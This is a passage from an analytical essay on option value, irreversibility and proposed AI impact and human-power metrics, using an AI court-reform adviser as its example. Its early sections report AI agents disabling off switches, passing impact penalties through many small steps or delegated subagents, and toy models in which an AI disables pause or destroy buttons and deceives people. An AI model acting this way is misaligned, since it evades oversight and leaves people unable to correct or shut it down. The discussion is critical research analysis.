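| Build on a still board with more fragile patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, but earned less |
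| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually earned nothing |

The cruder penalty prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation did on two of the three boards that did not change on their own. But that penalty became useless when the board did change on its own, and every society changes in this way.

Turner and colleagues suspected that one meaningless goal was enough because an agent that becomes worse at one goal usually becomes worse at most others. If they are right, it may be possible to measure options without agreeing on goals. But performance got worse with four or eight auxiliary goals, which surprised the team and which they could not explain. They also warned developers not to rely blindly on such a penalty, however well tested.

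More recent work still penalizes an action by comparing it with a cautious alternative, but it drops the attainable utilities, which require a full model of the agent's world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies this penalty to language-model agents by comparing the scores that several overseers, such as smaller models, give to the action and the alternative. This is more practical, but it measures the overseers' concern rather than what anyone is able to do.

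### Large effects from small steps

A simpler version of the 2019 agent learned by trial and error, without a model of its world, and it disabled the off switch. If it did nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now seemed to change almost nothing. At the team's discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 for a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step, but the measured change from disabling the switch was only 1.

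The same arithmetic understates the effect of longer plans. Suppose an agent can gain permanent control of a factory in ten steps, and that control is worth 1 per step to some auxiliary goal. Each step of the plan is compared with waiting one step and then continuing, so it counts as a change of about 1. The whole takeover counts as about 10, although control of the factory is worth 250 in total. An AI adviser that moved one court function to software each month could pass a monthly review in much the same way.

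The planning agent passed the off-switch test because it compared consequences over nine steps, long enough to include the shutdown. Looking further ahead helps only if the designers know how far ahead the damage would occur.

An agent can also build a second AI system that has no impact penalty and leave the work to it. The first agent then does nothing, so it incurs no further penalty. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that this trick undermines every impact measure that compares each action with one step of inaction, and *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* works through examples. If the baseline is a world where the first agent never acted, the trick doesn't defeat measures of the state of the world. But attainable utility measures one agent's abilities, so changing the baseline doesn't protect it in the same way.

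### The thief and the television

Even without loopholes, this penalty, like relative reachability, would concern only the AI's abilities. In a comment on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), Turner rejected the idea that the method works by keeping the AI able to do whatever people turn out to want. A thief who has stolen a television could easily give it back, but the owner may not be able to make him. Turner described the purpose as building an agent that reaches its goal without gaining or losing power. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the method similarly.

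A low penalty is therefore some evidence that an AI system hasn't become more powerful, but almost none about what people can still do themselves.

Empowerment is an older measure that works for people as well as machines. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the channel capacity between someone's actions and the states that follow, which is the most an observer could learn about the person's action from the result alone. If four switches each open a different door, a person choosing among them has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four open the same door, or each opens a door at random, an observer learns nothing about the choice from the result, and the person has 0 bits.

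But empowerment doesn't measure whether people can get the particular results they want. Suppose someone can choose between two coin tosses, one that produces red or blue and one that produces green or yellow. The colour always shows which toss they chose, so they have 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a person who can simply pick red or green. Yet they can't guarantee any particular colour. Empowerment also doesn't account for the mistakes people make when they have too many options. Turner and colleagues objected that it depends too much on how the analyst encodes the available actions.

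### Human power in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a human power metric that does refer to goals. They define a goal as a set of states that a person might want to reach. For each person, they calculate

X = Σ (probability of achieving the goal)^ζ, and power = log₂ X.

The sum covers every goal the person might have, so the AI doesn't need to guess which one they actually have. Each probability is how likely the person would be to achieve a goal if they had it, with a discount for delay. This probability depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, habits and beliefs about each other, and on how the AI itself will act.

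Setting the exponent ζ (zeta) above 1 gives more weight to goals that a person can achieve reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. With that value, someone who can choose between two sure outcomes has X = 1² + 1² = 2, and log₂ X is 1 bit. The person choosing between two coin tosses has four goals, each achievable with probability 1/2, so X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and log₂ X is 0 bits.

The metric also distinguishes futures that people can choose from futures that might happen by chance. In the society with ten equally likely futures from the discussion of viatopia, a person who could steer it to any of the ten would have log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If chance decides, X is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and everyone has −3.3 bits. Setting ζ to 2 makes these two values equal in size and opposite in sign, which is one reason for choosing it.

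A single future that nobody can change scores 0 bits, because one goal is certain and the rest are impossible. A prisoner with a fixed sentence therefore has more measured power than one whose sentence depends on the roll of a die. This makes some sense, since the first prisoner can plan, but it means that unpredictability alone lowers measured power.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of the formula from axioms. For example, adding a goal that nobody can reach shouldn't change a person's power, shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase it, and power in two unrelated parts of life should add up. Together with a few technical conditions, these axioms leave only the logarithm of a sum of powers, with an exponent ζ greater than 1, but they don't determine the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham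 also call their formula for the probability itself a pragmatic choice, the simplest one that fits.

### Adding people together

If an AI system simply maximised the total number of bits, it could give nearly all the power to a few people. The 2025 paper avoids this with an aggregate that, with its outer exponent set to 1 for simplicity, is

−Σ 1/X,

where the sum runs over people. If two people each have X = 4, or 2 bits, the aggregate is −(1/4 + 1/4) = −0.5. If one has X = 16 and the other has X = 1, they still have 4 bits in total, but the aggregate is −(1/16 + 1), or −1.06. The 2026 version takes a logarithm, so the result is in bits, but ranks these cases the same way.

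Heitzig and Potham chose this form partly to protect a person's last choice. If someone with two options loses one, their X falls from 2 to 1 and the aggregate falls by 0.5. Another person who starts with X = 2 will always add less than 0.5, however much power they gain, so their gain can't make up for the loss.

The gains of two people can, however, outweigh a third person's loss of their last choice. If two people each go from X = 2 to X = 8, they add a total of 0.75 to the aggregate, so it rises despite the third person's loss. The 2026 paper gives a general rule for a version that replaces 1/X with 1/X^ξ (xi). Gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 people who start with 1 bit each can't make up for the loss. Protecting one resident against the gains of ten million others would require a ξ of more than 23. At that value, the aggregate would depend almost entirely on the least powerful person and would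 hardly change if everyone else lost most of their options.

Another problem is that the aggregate depends on population size. If a third person with X = 4 joins the two who already have that value, the aggregate falls from −0.5 to −0.75, although nobody has lost anything. According to both papers, applying the metric on a very large scale would raise problems of population ethics, including who counts as human.

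A more immediate problem for judging social change is that people can achieve some things only together. A voter might want either the government or the opposition to win the next election. One vote almost never decides the result, and the model averages over what other voters might want, so each goal has a probability of about 1/2 whatever the voter does. X is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, or −1 bit. If the government abolishes elections, one goal becomes certain and the other impossible, so X rises to 1, or 0 bits. By this measure, every voter's power over these two goals increases by one bit, even though they have all lost the vote.

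A footnote in the 2026 paper suggests a remedy, which is to calculate power for groups as well as individuals. The electorate as a whole can bring about either result when there are elections, so it has 1 bit of power with them and 0 bits without them. A version of the measure for whole societies would need this change, and somebody would have to decide which groups to count. A church, a trade union and a region seeking independence all have goals that their members can't achieve alone.

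### What an AI with this goal would do

The 2025 paper tests the metric in one small simulation. A person in a gridworld is stuck behind a locked door, and an AI robot doesn't know where they want to go. The robot treats every open square as a possible goal and learns only from changes in the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour even when the AI doesn't know the person's goal, but the experiment included only one person and no conflicts of interest.

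The other results come from calculations on toy models. An AI that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but the AI in these models would stop at (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably people pick what they want. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number is about six. A person would score 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. The score is lower at twenty than at six because the person would usually pick the wrong option.

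The AI would also hesitate before doing anything irreversible. Once it has carried out an irreversible order, the person can't change their mind, so a delay leaves them with power for longer. Asking for confirmation also catches mistakes. The AI would still obey in the end, because an order it never carried out would give the person no option at all. For someone who makes a mistake 10% of the time, the formula in the 2025 paper has the AI ask for confirmation twice. The formula in the 2026 paper, which also counts the time taken by the first attempt, has it ask once. The finding that the AI should hesitate seems more robust than the exact number of times it should ask.

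Other derived behaviour is less welcome. Heitzig and Potham let the AI enable or disable two buttons, one that lets a person pause it and one that lets them destroy it. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently take away the power people get from its help. It leaves the destroy button working only if it expects people almost never to press it. In one case from the 2026 paper, a person has a power of 100 with the AI and 90 without it. If the AI expects them to press pause more than about one time in eleven, it disables the pause button as well.

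This follows directly from avoiding irreversible losses of human power, and it would leave people with an AI system they could never get rid of. The AI treats the choice to live without AI as one goal among many and weighs it against everything it could help people do.

In another toy model, the AI deceives people for their own good. Two people can each cooperate or not. If they correctly predict each other, one is certain to achieve their goal and the other has a 1/3 chance. If each wrongly expects the other not to cooperate, both cooperate and each has a 3/4 chance. With ζ = 2, the aggregate is higher in the second case (−3.6) than in the first (−10), so the AI would encourage the false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power. They suggest an extra penalty to discourage this kind of lie.

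### The model and the list of goals

All of this assumes the AI has a good model of the world. To measure a society's power, it would have to predict each person's chance of achieving each of many goals if they tried, even though they will never try most of them. Exact calculation works only for small worlds. The 2025 paper also describes a learning method for larger ones, but Heitzig and Potham were unsure whether the method's second stage would always converge on an answer.

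Errors in the model matter more if the AI chooses actions by their score, since it will tend to pick the ones whose benefits the model overestimates. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of what people can do. As a partial safeguard, their AI maximises "softly", favouring actions with higher scores without always taking the highest. They also call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

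Lists of goals can mislead just as lists of states can. Suppose a person is certain to succeed in training as a nurse, lawyer, farmer or driver. They have 2 bits of power, and lose 1 bit if a reform closes nursing and law. If an analyst's list splits "driver" into five kinds of bus driver, the person starts with eight goals and ends with six, and the loss is only 0.4 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise this risk and suggest treating every state in the model as a goal, which removes the separate list but brings back the earlier problem of how finely to describe the states. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, but this requires the kind of knowledge about people that the method was designed to do without. Weighting also raises the question of whether every option deserves to be kept.

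The metric's treatment of dependence on the AI is easier to correct. The probabilities include the AI's help, so people who can do a great deal with the system and nothing without it score highly. The metric could therefore hide the loss of skills modelled in *The enrichment paradox*. An appendix to the 2026 paper proposes that the AI should assume it may stop working at any step, temporarily or for good, which gives it a reason to keep people capable. An overseer could also calculate everyone's power with and without the AI, and track both numbers.

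### Raising power or keeping it from falling

Attainable utility preservation is meant to keep an agent's abilities close to what they would have been. An AI system that maximises human power would have to do much more. It has reason to remove every restriction it can find on what people can do, including some that other people imposed on purpose. If power is roughly proportional to money, it also has reason to split money equally between people. Aiming to increase people's options doesn't make a policy cautious or neutral. Equality may be a good cause, but an AI that redistributed a country's wealth to give people more options would be making a bold and probably irreversible change.

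Heitzig and Potham also describe a more modest use, in which the AI does other work under a constraint that protects human power. In one version, it may take an action only if the expected long-term aggregate is at least as high as it would be if people's present power continued. This gives the AI no reason to remake society to raise the score, but they caution that such constraints may sometimes leave it with no permissible action.

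The constraint would be too strict in another way as a rule for societies. People often give up options to get something they want more, as when countries sign a binding treaty. A floor under human power would block any such agreement that put more goals out of reach than it made achievable, however much the signatories gained.

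## How much is it worth paying to keep an option open?

To judge whether a binding treaty is worthwhile, we have to estimate the value of the options its signatories give up. Environmental economists worked out how to do this for decisions about forests in 1974.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. Sunstein (2008) retells their example of a redwood forest in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. A government can preserve the forest this year and still allow logging next year, but once loggers have cut the trees down, nobody can restore the forest. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

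Both papers concluded that even a government that doesn't mind taking risks will make too many irreversible decisions if it replaces every uncertain benefit with its average and then compares the totals. The averages leave out the chance that the government will know more next year and could then choose differently. Arrow and Fisher therefore wanted the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". Economists call this adjustment quasi-option value because they already used "option value" for the extra amount that people who dislike risk might pay to keep a park open in case they ever want to visit it.

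### A reform that nobody can undo

Suppose the officials whose AI adviser wants to merge the courts think the reform has a 0.6 chance of working. If it works, it is worth 40, in whatever units they use to compare policies. If it fails, it is worth −50, and they can't undo it. Keeping the old courts is worth 0. Acting now is therefore worth

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4.

A conventional cost-benefit analysis would compare 4 with 0 and recommend the reform.

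The officials could instead wait a year, at a cost of 5, while a commission studies countries that have tried something similar. If the study correctly shows whether the reform will work, they will merge the courts only if it will, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 − 5 = 19.

If X is the uncertain payoff of the reform, the quasi-option value is

E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0).

In the first term, the officials learn what X is and then choose between the reform and the old courts, which gives 0.6 × 40 = 24. In the second, they choose knowing only the average, which gives 4. The difference, 20, is the most they should pay to wait for a conclusive study. This difference can't be negative, because people who learn something can still make the choice they would have made without it.

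The study is worth less if the officials are already nearly certain. If the study costs 5, they should wait for it when they put the chance of success between 12.5% and 90%. Above 90%, they should merge the courts now, and below 12.5%, they should drop the idea without studying it.

Most studies are less than conclusive. Suppose this one gives the right answer with probability q, whether the reform is good or bad, and the officials follow its advice. They then make a good reform with probability 0.6q and a bad one with probability 0.4(1 − q), so waiting is worth

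0.6q × 40 − 0.4(1 − q) × 50 − 5 = 44q − 25.

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if q exceeds about 0.66. A study that is right 80% of the time makes waiting worth 10.2, but one that is right 60% of the time makes it worth only 1.4. In the second case, the officials would do better to go ahead at once, even though they can never undo the reform. If they would learn nothing, waiting only lowers the value of the same gamble by 5.

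The value of waiting also depends on whether officials act on the findings. Suppose the study is conclusive, but officials follow it with probability a and otherwise merge the courts whatever it finds. Waiting is then worth 20a − 1, which is better than acting now if a is above 0.25. If the study is right only 80% of the time, a has to be above 0.45.

Governments already pay for this kind of learning. As Sunstein describes, the US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write a statement of environmental effects before they build a road through a pristine area or license a nuclear power plant. Courts have insisted that agencies write the statement early enough to consider the effects before making irreversible commitments. These statements can be slow and expensive to produce. By the arithmetic above, they are worth the money only if they are accurate enough and could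 change the decision.

### The value of waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave a different number for a similar problem in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a book about how firms should time their investments. *Option value, an introductory guide* works through one of their examples. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will permanently change to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, even though the firm loses the first year's sale. The difference of $173 is the value of waiting.

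For the court reform, the value of waiting for a conclusive study is 19 − 4 = 15, while the quasi-option value is 20. According to Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, quasi-option value is what people gain by learning if they have already postponed the decision, whereas Dixit and Pindyck's value is the gain from postponing it, given that they will learn, and so takes account of what is lost through the delay. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two were formally equivalent, but Traeger reports that Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not. For the court reform, they are equal only if nothing is lost by waiting.

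The distinction matters when somebody defends a delay by saying it has a positive option value. If waiting cost 25 instead of 5, the quasi-option value of the study would still be 20, but waiting would yield −1, compared with 4 from acting now. The officials should then act now, and the value of waiting would be 0. To decide using quasi-option value, officials have to add it to what they would get by postponing without learning anything. With the original cost of 5, the total is 20 + (4 − 5) = 19, which is more than the 4 from acting now.

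Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that AI systems designed to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early because they treat each decision as a single calculation. This is a fair criticism of a system that compares 4 with 0. But 19 is also an expected value, and the OECD chapter on the subject stresses that decisions that allow for learning still rest on expected values. An AI adviser that includes "wait and see" among its choices would avoid the mistake. Estimating how much anyone would learn in a year, and whether the government would listen, would be harder.

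Few people have tried to measure quasi-option value in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest. But quasi-option value affected the result much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to the clean-up now instead of taking another year to learn about it. This compensation came to more than 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up itself, though the survey had only 158 respondents. Laboratory subjects in *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* also chose more flexible positions when they expected to learn more. These results suggest that people value the chance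 to learn, but give little idea of what that chance would be worth in a reform of a country's courts.

### When irreversibility does not favour waiting

For a yes-or-no choice like the court reform, the prospect of learning more never strengthens the case for acting irreversibly now. This rule has exceptions when people choose how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept a lower standard of living at one time in exchange for a higher one at another.

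A more common problem is that waiting can also close options. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delaying an action often gradually reduces its benefits and sometimes misses the only chance to take it. Suppose the reform is a term limit, and the president may soon be strong enough to block it. By waiting, the officials would keep the option of not having a term limit but risk losing the option of having one.

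The table shows how bad the effects of waiting can be before the officials should act now. Each row changes only one assumption in the original example.

| What waiting does | They should still wait for a conclusive study if | They should still wait for a study that is right 80% of the time if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs more than expected | the cost is below 20 | the cost is below 11.2 |
| May make the reform impossible | the chance of this is below 62% | the chance of this is below 41% |
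| Causes permanent damage if the reform was needed | the damage is below 25 | the damage is below 10.3 |

In the last row, both choices are irreversible. Sunstein's main example is climate change. Greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that cutting emissions now buys an option to slow or stop global warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein agrees that this matters, but replies that money spent on cleaner power stations can't be recovered either. A country that replaces coal with nuclear power also takes on new irreversible risks. Some economists have used the same theory to argue for investing less in cutting emissions until more is known.

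Irreversibility therefore doesn't settle the question of when to act. Sunstein thinks the permanent losses from climate change justify the permanent costs of larger emissions cuts, but he bases this on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side. In MacAskill's choice between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to invest in wisdom, either option can also cause permanent losses. If society slows down, some people will die of diseases that it could have cured, and if it speeds up, it may commit itself to a future it would have rejected on reflection.

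Sunstein notes that irreversible changes can be harmless, like losing a wisdom tooth. So a government that wants to pay extra to avoid irreversible change has to say how much each change matters.

### Counting options and valuing them

The officials could calculate the value of waiting because they had the numbers 40 and −50. People who don't know what a good society looks like have no such numbers, so they may prefer to count options without valuing them.

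Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu explored where this leads in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). They started with three conditions for ranking sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

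They proved that counting the options is the only ranking that meets all three conditions. The last condition is the hardest to accept. If a country's only choice is court software from one supplier, it gains a little freedom when it can also buy almost identical software from another. Adding that second supplier's software would give much more freedom to a country whose only choice is human judges, but counting treats the two gains as equal.

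David Kreps had already taken the other approach in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He imagined people who choose a menu today and a meal from it later, without knowing what they will feel like eating. If their preferences between menus meet certain conditions of consistency, they behave as if they valued each menu by the formula

value of menu = Σ (utility of the best meal on it for that taste),

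where the sum runs over the tastes they might turn out to have, and each utility already reflects how likely that taste is. An extra meal adds value only if it would be the best choice for at least one of those tastes. The formula has the same structure as the first term of quasi-option value, because in both cases people first learn something and then choose the best option available.

Kreps's diners know which menus they prefer, and an economist can work backwards from this to a set of possible tastes, though more than one set will fit. A society with an unspecified future can't supply even that much. One response is to list many value systems and average over them. Suppose three of them score three ways of running the courts out of 10:

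| Arrangement | Values speed | Values accountability | Values local control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate courts | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Merged courts with human judges | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| All-software courts | 10 | 1 | 2 |

If the country has to commit now and gives each value system equal weight, its best choice is separate courts, which score 6.3 on average. If it can keep both separate courts and software courts open until it learns which value system is right, it can expect a score of (10 + 8 + 9)/3 = 9, so keeping both open is worth up to 2.7 points. The expected score would be 7.7 with separate and merged courts, and 6.7 with merged and software courts. Counting the open options would give every pair the same score, 2. It would record a loss if the country gave up merged courts and kept the other two, although this wouldn't lower the best available score under any value system on the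 list.

As with lists of states or goals, the result depends on who writes the list. If an analyst splits "values speed" into three versions with the same scores, the pair of merged and software courts rises to 8 and the pair of separate and merged courts falls to 7, which reverses their order. Averaging also puts every loss on one scale, whether or not the people who suffer it would accept that scale. It is not obvious that 10 points for speed are worth as much as 10 for local control. Sunstein observes that when people mourn a lost species, they may mean that nothing else is like it, which is different from saying that it was worth a lot of money.

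Despite these difficulties, separate and software courts are the best pair to keep open whatever weights the analyst chooses, because the top option under each value system on the list is one of the two. Averaging over value systems is most useful for finding options like these, or losses that almost everybody would regret, such as human extinction or the loss of any means of correcting mistakes. It is much less useful for comparing options that some people treasure and others despise. It also can't include values that nobody has thought of yet, which matters because MacAskill's case for keeping options open depends on the expectation that later generations will see errors that people today don't.

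### Options that people should close

The eradication of smallpox looks like a counterexample to the idea that keeping options open is good. In 1980, the World Health Assembly declared that smallpox no longer existed in nature. Vaccination had ruled out every future in which the disease kept spreading as before, and few people would want those futures back.

Smallpox eradication is a counterexample to counting options, but not to valuing them. Quasi-option value comes from the chance of learning something that would change the decision, and it is hard to think of a discovery that would have made people want to keep smallpox in circulation. Similarly, if the court reform were certain to be worth either 40 or 10, a study of it would be worth nothing because neither result would change the decision, even though the reform was irreversible. But governments have repeatedly put off destroying the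 last laboratory samples of the smallpox virus, partly because researchers might still learn something from them.

This answer works only when people agree on which options are bad. Nate Soares (2022) argues in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* that the developers of very powerful AI should avoid locking in anyone's present morals, and he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs. A commenter who gives special weight to suffering replied that keeping the future free also keeps torture possible. The commenter most feared being offered a button that would end all suffering but also impose the commenter's own opinions about what makes a good life.

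No measure of option value could settle whether the commenter should press the button, because the answer depends on how bad the suffering is compared with the loss of everything else. But the example suggests looking for interventions that rule out fewer futures. A ban on torture rules out a small set of futures that nearly every value system condemns, while enforcing one person's idea of the good life rules out almost all futures.

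A second objection is that societies need to keep some options closed, as MacAskill accepts when he asks for structures that are hard to overturn. Such structures are compatible with openness if they close a few options to protect many others. For example, a constitution that prevents a president from cancelling elections removes one of the president's options so that voters can choose again at each later election.

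Closing an option can also create new ones, because other people respond to it. Suppose two countries would both like to dismantle their missiles, but neither will do so while the other could rearm overnight. A treaty that makes rearming very difficult takes an option away from each country and makes disarmament possible. The proof that quasi-option value is never negative assumes that nothing else changes when a decision-maker keeps an option, so it does not apply when other people respond to that choice, and keeping the option can then be a disadvantage.

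Even when flexibility is worth having, it may benefit some people and burden others. Sunstein describes judges who rule only on the facts of the case before them and leave the wider question for later. They keep their own options open, but other people have to work out what to do in the meantime. An AI adviser that kept every tax rule provisional would similarly make it hard for people to plan their pensions.

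### Who will choose later

Quasi-option value rests on the assumption that someone will learn what is best and then do it. Over a year, that will probably be the same officials who kept the option open, but over a century it will be people who haven't been born or AI systems that nobody has built.

This assumption matters a lot in longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. *Option value, an introductory guide* mentions that effective altruists have used option value to argue for reducing existential risk. Extinction is irreversible, so people who are unsure whether the future will be good can still try to keep humanity alive and let later generations, who will know more, decide what to do. This argument is weakened by the possibility that later generations will know more and still choose badly.

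In the earlier example of a society with ten open futures, one was worth V*, the value of a best feasible future, and nine were worth a tenth of that. Suppose its people have a probability c of finding the good future and choosing it, and otherwise end up in one of the ten at random. The expected value of the society is then

c × V* + (1 − c) × 0.19 V*.

MacAskill's test for a viatopia requires an expected value of at least half of V*, so c must be at least 0.38. All ten futures are open whatever the value of c.

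If people today could commit to a future certain to be worth 0.3 V*, leaving the choice open would be better only if c were above about 0.14. That threshold is fairly low, which supports caution about locking in a mediocre future. But the formula assumes that people who fail to find the good future choose at random. A ruler who deliberately chose a bad future would do worse than chance, which would raise the threshold.

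Soares is optimistic about the people who would decide later. He wants AI developers first to remove the immediate danger that AI will destroy humanity, then to leave the question of how to shape the future to a process that allows for moral growth and can take as long as people need. He also expects that anyone able to make powerful AI safe would be unusually competent and sane, and would tend to want to leave room for others to choose. That last inference is the least secure, because skill at controlling AI is only weak evidence of a willingness to give up control. His plan may also require a small group to act on everyone's behalf at the start. Another commenter called that risky and wanted governments to look harder at international agreements. If the small group then kept its power, humanity would lose most of the options the plan was meant to preserve.

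Later decisions may also be worst when they matter most. In the court example, waiting for a conclusive study was worthwhile if the officials had more than a 25% chance of heeding it. That calculation assumed they were equally likely to heed good and bad news. Suppose the reform fails only if its backers designed it to serve themselves, and that those backers would ignore any study that exposed them. The officials would then act on the findings 60% of the time, well above the threshold. But they would heed only findings that favored the merger, so they would merge the courts whatever the commission found. Waiting would be worth −1, the same as if they had learned nothing.

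## Is there a usable index of how reversible a policy is?

No general index of how reversible policies are appears to be in established use, though one would help with option-value calculations. The calculations for the court reform assumed that the officials could never undo it, but real policies are seldom that clear-cut. Researchers have measured parts of the problem, such as what the law requires for a repeal, how long policies last, how often governments retreat from reforms and what it costs to replace something already built. Several scores for AI projects also include reversibility as one component.

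### What the law allows

The quickest substitute for an index is to check what kind of legal act created a policy. The Arizona Public Health Association's *Public Health Policies Have a Shelf Life* (2026) suggests judging the durability of recent US health policies by whether they are laws passed by Congress, agency regulations or executive orders. A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but repealing a law takes a majority in both houses of Congress.

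In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande (2024) examined nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had never formally revoked about three-quarters of them, although on the view above, executive orders should disappear quickly.

Revoking an order may also achieve very little. In 2015, President Obama recalled some military equipment from local police forces, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. President Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the Defense Department scrapped most of what the police had returned, and in Michigan the National Guard destroyed the old vehicles in target practice. The revocation ended Obama's policy completely but had no practical effect on the equipment police forces held. Similarly, President Biden paused work on the wall along the Mexican border, but the sections Trump had built are still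 standing.

Lowande classed an order's results as "immutable" if the order gave up government assets, physically moved or altered property, or set aside property or staff for a particular purpose. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the others. In the first full presidential term after an order was issued, presidents were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to revoke it if its results were immutable; the average revocation rate was 11%.

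This is close to a reversibility measure that anyone could apply to a new order by reading it, and independent coders agreed 89% of the time. But the label is only a yes or no, based on the order's text instead of what happened afterwards. An order that sets up a commission counts as mutable even if the commission's advice leads to the sale of public land. The revocation rate is even harder to interpret, since presidents may leave an order in force because they like it or because there is nothing left to undo. *Persistent unilateral action* adds another explanation, the power of interest groups, which nobody could identify from the legal text.

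Even for constitutions, which state how many votes an amendment needs, a legal index may be a poor guide to how easily they can be amended. Indexes of amendment difficulty typically give a country points for each hurdle, such as a two-thirds majority or a referendum. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2015) argued that these rules explain much less than people assume. They found that a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitudes to changing the constitution, predicted amendments better than the formal rules did. They estimated this culture from how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

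That proxy isn't available for a country's first constitution, and it has the same problem as the revocation rate. Japan went more than 75 years without amending its 1947 constitution. The reason may be that amendment was too hard, that too few people wanted it, or both.

### How long policies last

Another approach is to follow policies for decades and see which survive. The most thorough study of this kind, which Cowen (2023) highlighted in *Persistence in policy*, is by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff. Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 US state policies that voters had accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing.

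The study uses close votes because popular policies are both more likely to pass and more likely to last, so a simple count of surviving policies would exaggerate the effect of passing. Its method, a regression discontinuity design, compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that wins 49.5%, and bad weather on polling day might have reversed the results. If far more of the narrow winners than the narrow losers are in force decades later, passing the vote is the likely cause.

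Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force. So were just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed, because they were passed later.

Most of the policies that narrowly failed but eventually passed did so within the first few years or decades. After that, the gap between policies that had narrowly passed and those that had narrowly failed shrank very slowly. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years. He also estimates that passing a policy adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time it spends in force, but this figure assumes that the gap keeps shrinking slowly beyond the period the data cover.

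Loss of attention is the explanation that best fits the evidence. A policy usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back to its normal level, which for most policies is too low for anyone to organise a repeal or a second attempt, so the result stands whichever way the vote went. Policies persisted less if they directly affected more people or if newspapers had covered them more before the election season. Neither their effect on the state budget nor their importance, rated on a five-point scale, made a difference. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people came to support policies because they had passed.

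The results therefore suggest that many old policies are still in force for reasons that have little to do with what voters want now. A legislature could repeal such a policy quickly but will probably leave it alone for generations. This is a milder form of the case where rulers could change society but will not, except that here nobody has decided to keep things as they are. If an AI adviser made hundreds of dull technical changes, they would be the kind that tend to last. But AI could also make it much easier to search old laws for mistakes, and data from the past century can't show which effect would be larger.

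Persistence is still a poor index of reversibility on its own. A popular traffic rule and a pension scheme that is too expensive to unwind might both last 80 years, though only the pension scheme is hard to reverse. The study also records whether a policy or some version of it is in force, so it may miss looser substitutes. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of laws and foreign referendums, but bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, as did some taxes. In a simulation, the effect of passing a policy with more than 55% support was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because such policies were more likely to pass eventually anyway.

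### When defeated policies come back

Attention doesn't always fade, particularly if an organised group wants to try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 local referendums on paying to preserve open land in the United States between 1988 and 2012. They too compared narrow wins with narrow defeats. Over the next five years, towns that had narrowly rejected a proposal held 0.47 more referendums than towns that had narrowly accepted one, and passed 0.28 more.

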